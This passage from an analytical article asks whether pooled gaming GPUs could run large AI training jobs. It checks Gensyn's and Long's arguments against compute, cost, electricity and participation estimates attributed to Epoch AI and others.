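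That forecast is about the frontier, which keeps growing. Gensyn cites a projection of 2 × 10^29 FLOP for the largest runs in 2030, which is 2,000 times the larger of the two runs considered here. Epoch AI could be right about the frontier even if a pool completed a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP before then. The forecast also isn't specific to gaming cards. Epoch AI counts 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips worldwide at the end of 2025, many of which could be idle for long periods. The 10^25 run would take about 2,900 H100s if they were in one datacenter, or 0.02% of that stock, so pools of spare servers could reach this size without gaming cards.

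Long expects payment to attract far more compute than any company can gather in one place. Long argues that the cost of training matters less than the quality of the model, because users switch to the best model and their usage pays back the higher cost. Long also argues that homes need no expensive cooling, that small sites can use cheap surplus energy, and that cards can often sit idle as long as the whole network is fast.

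Gensyn also argues that people who contribute computing power or data could own part of the resulting model, with the largest rewards going to early participants. It expects the cost of frontier training to exclude all but a few companies, giving others a strong reason to pool their resources.

The argument about quality depends on a pool becoming larger than a datacenter, and there aren't enough existing gaming cards for that. On paper, all the RTX 3090s, 4090s and 5090s in the Steam estimate equal about 300,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's New Carlisle site alone had about that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Long's prediction would require tens of millions of smaller cards or a large amount of new hardware bought for the purpose.

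Savings on cooling can't make up the difference in cost either, because the middle-case pool uses more than 20 times as much electricity as the H100s themselves. Many companies and governments can already afford a datacenter run of 10^25 FLOP, at $21 million. The financial pressure that Gensyn describes is much stronger for the largest runs, which are also the hardest to do on pooled cards.

Shared ownership is harder to judge, because no project has tested it at this scale. Some people would pay more for a model that no single company controls. But the middle case for 10^25 FLOP would need more than 300 times as many participants as the 612 IP addresses that asked to join Pluralis-8B, and each participant would need a gaming card.
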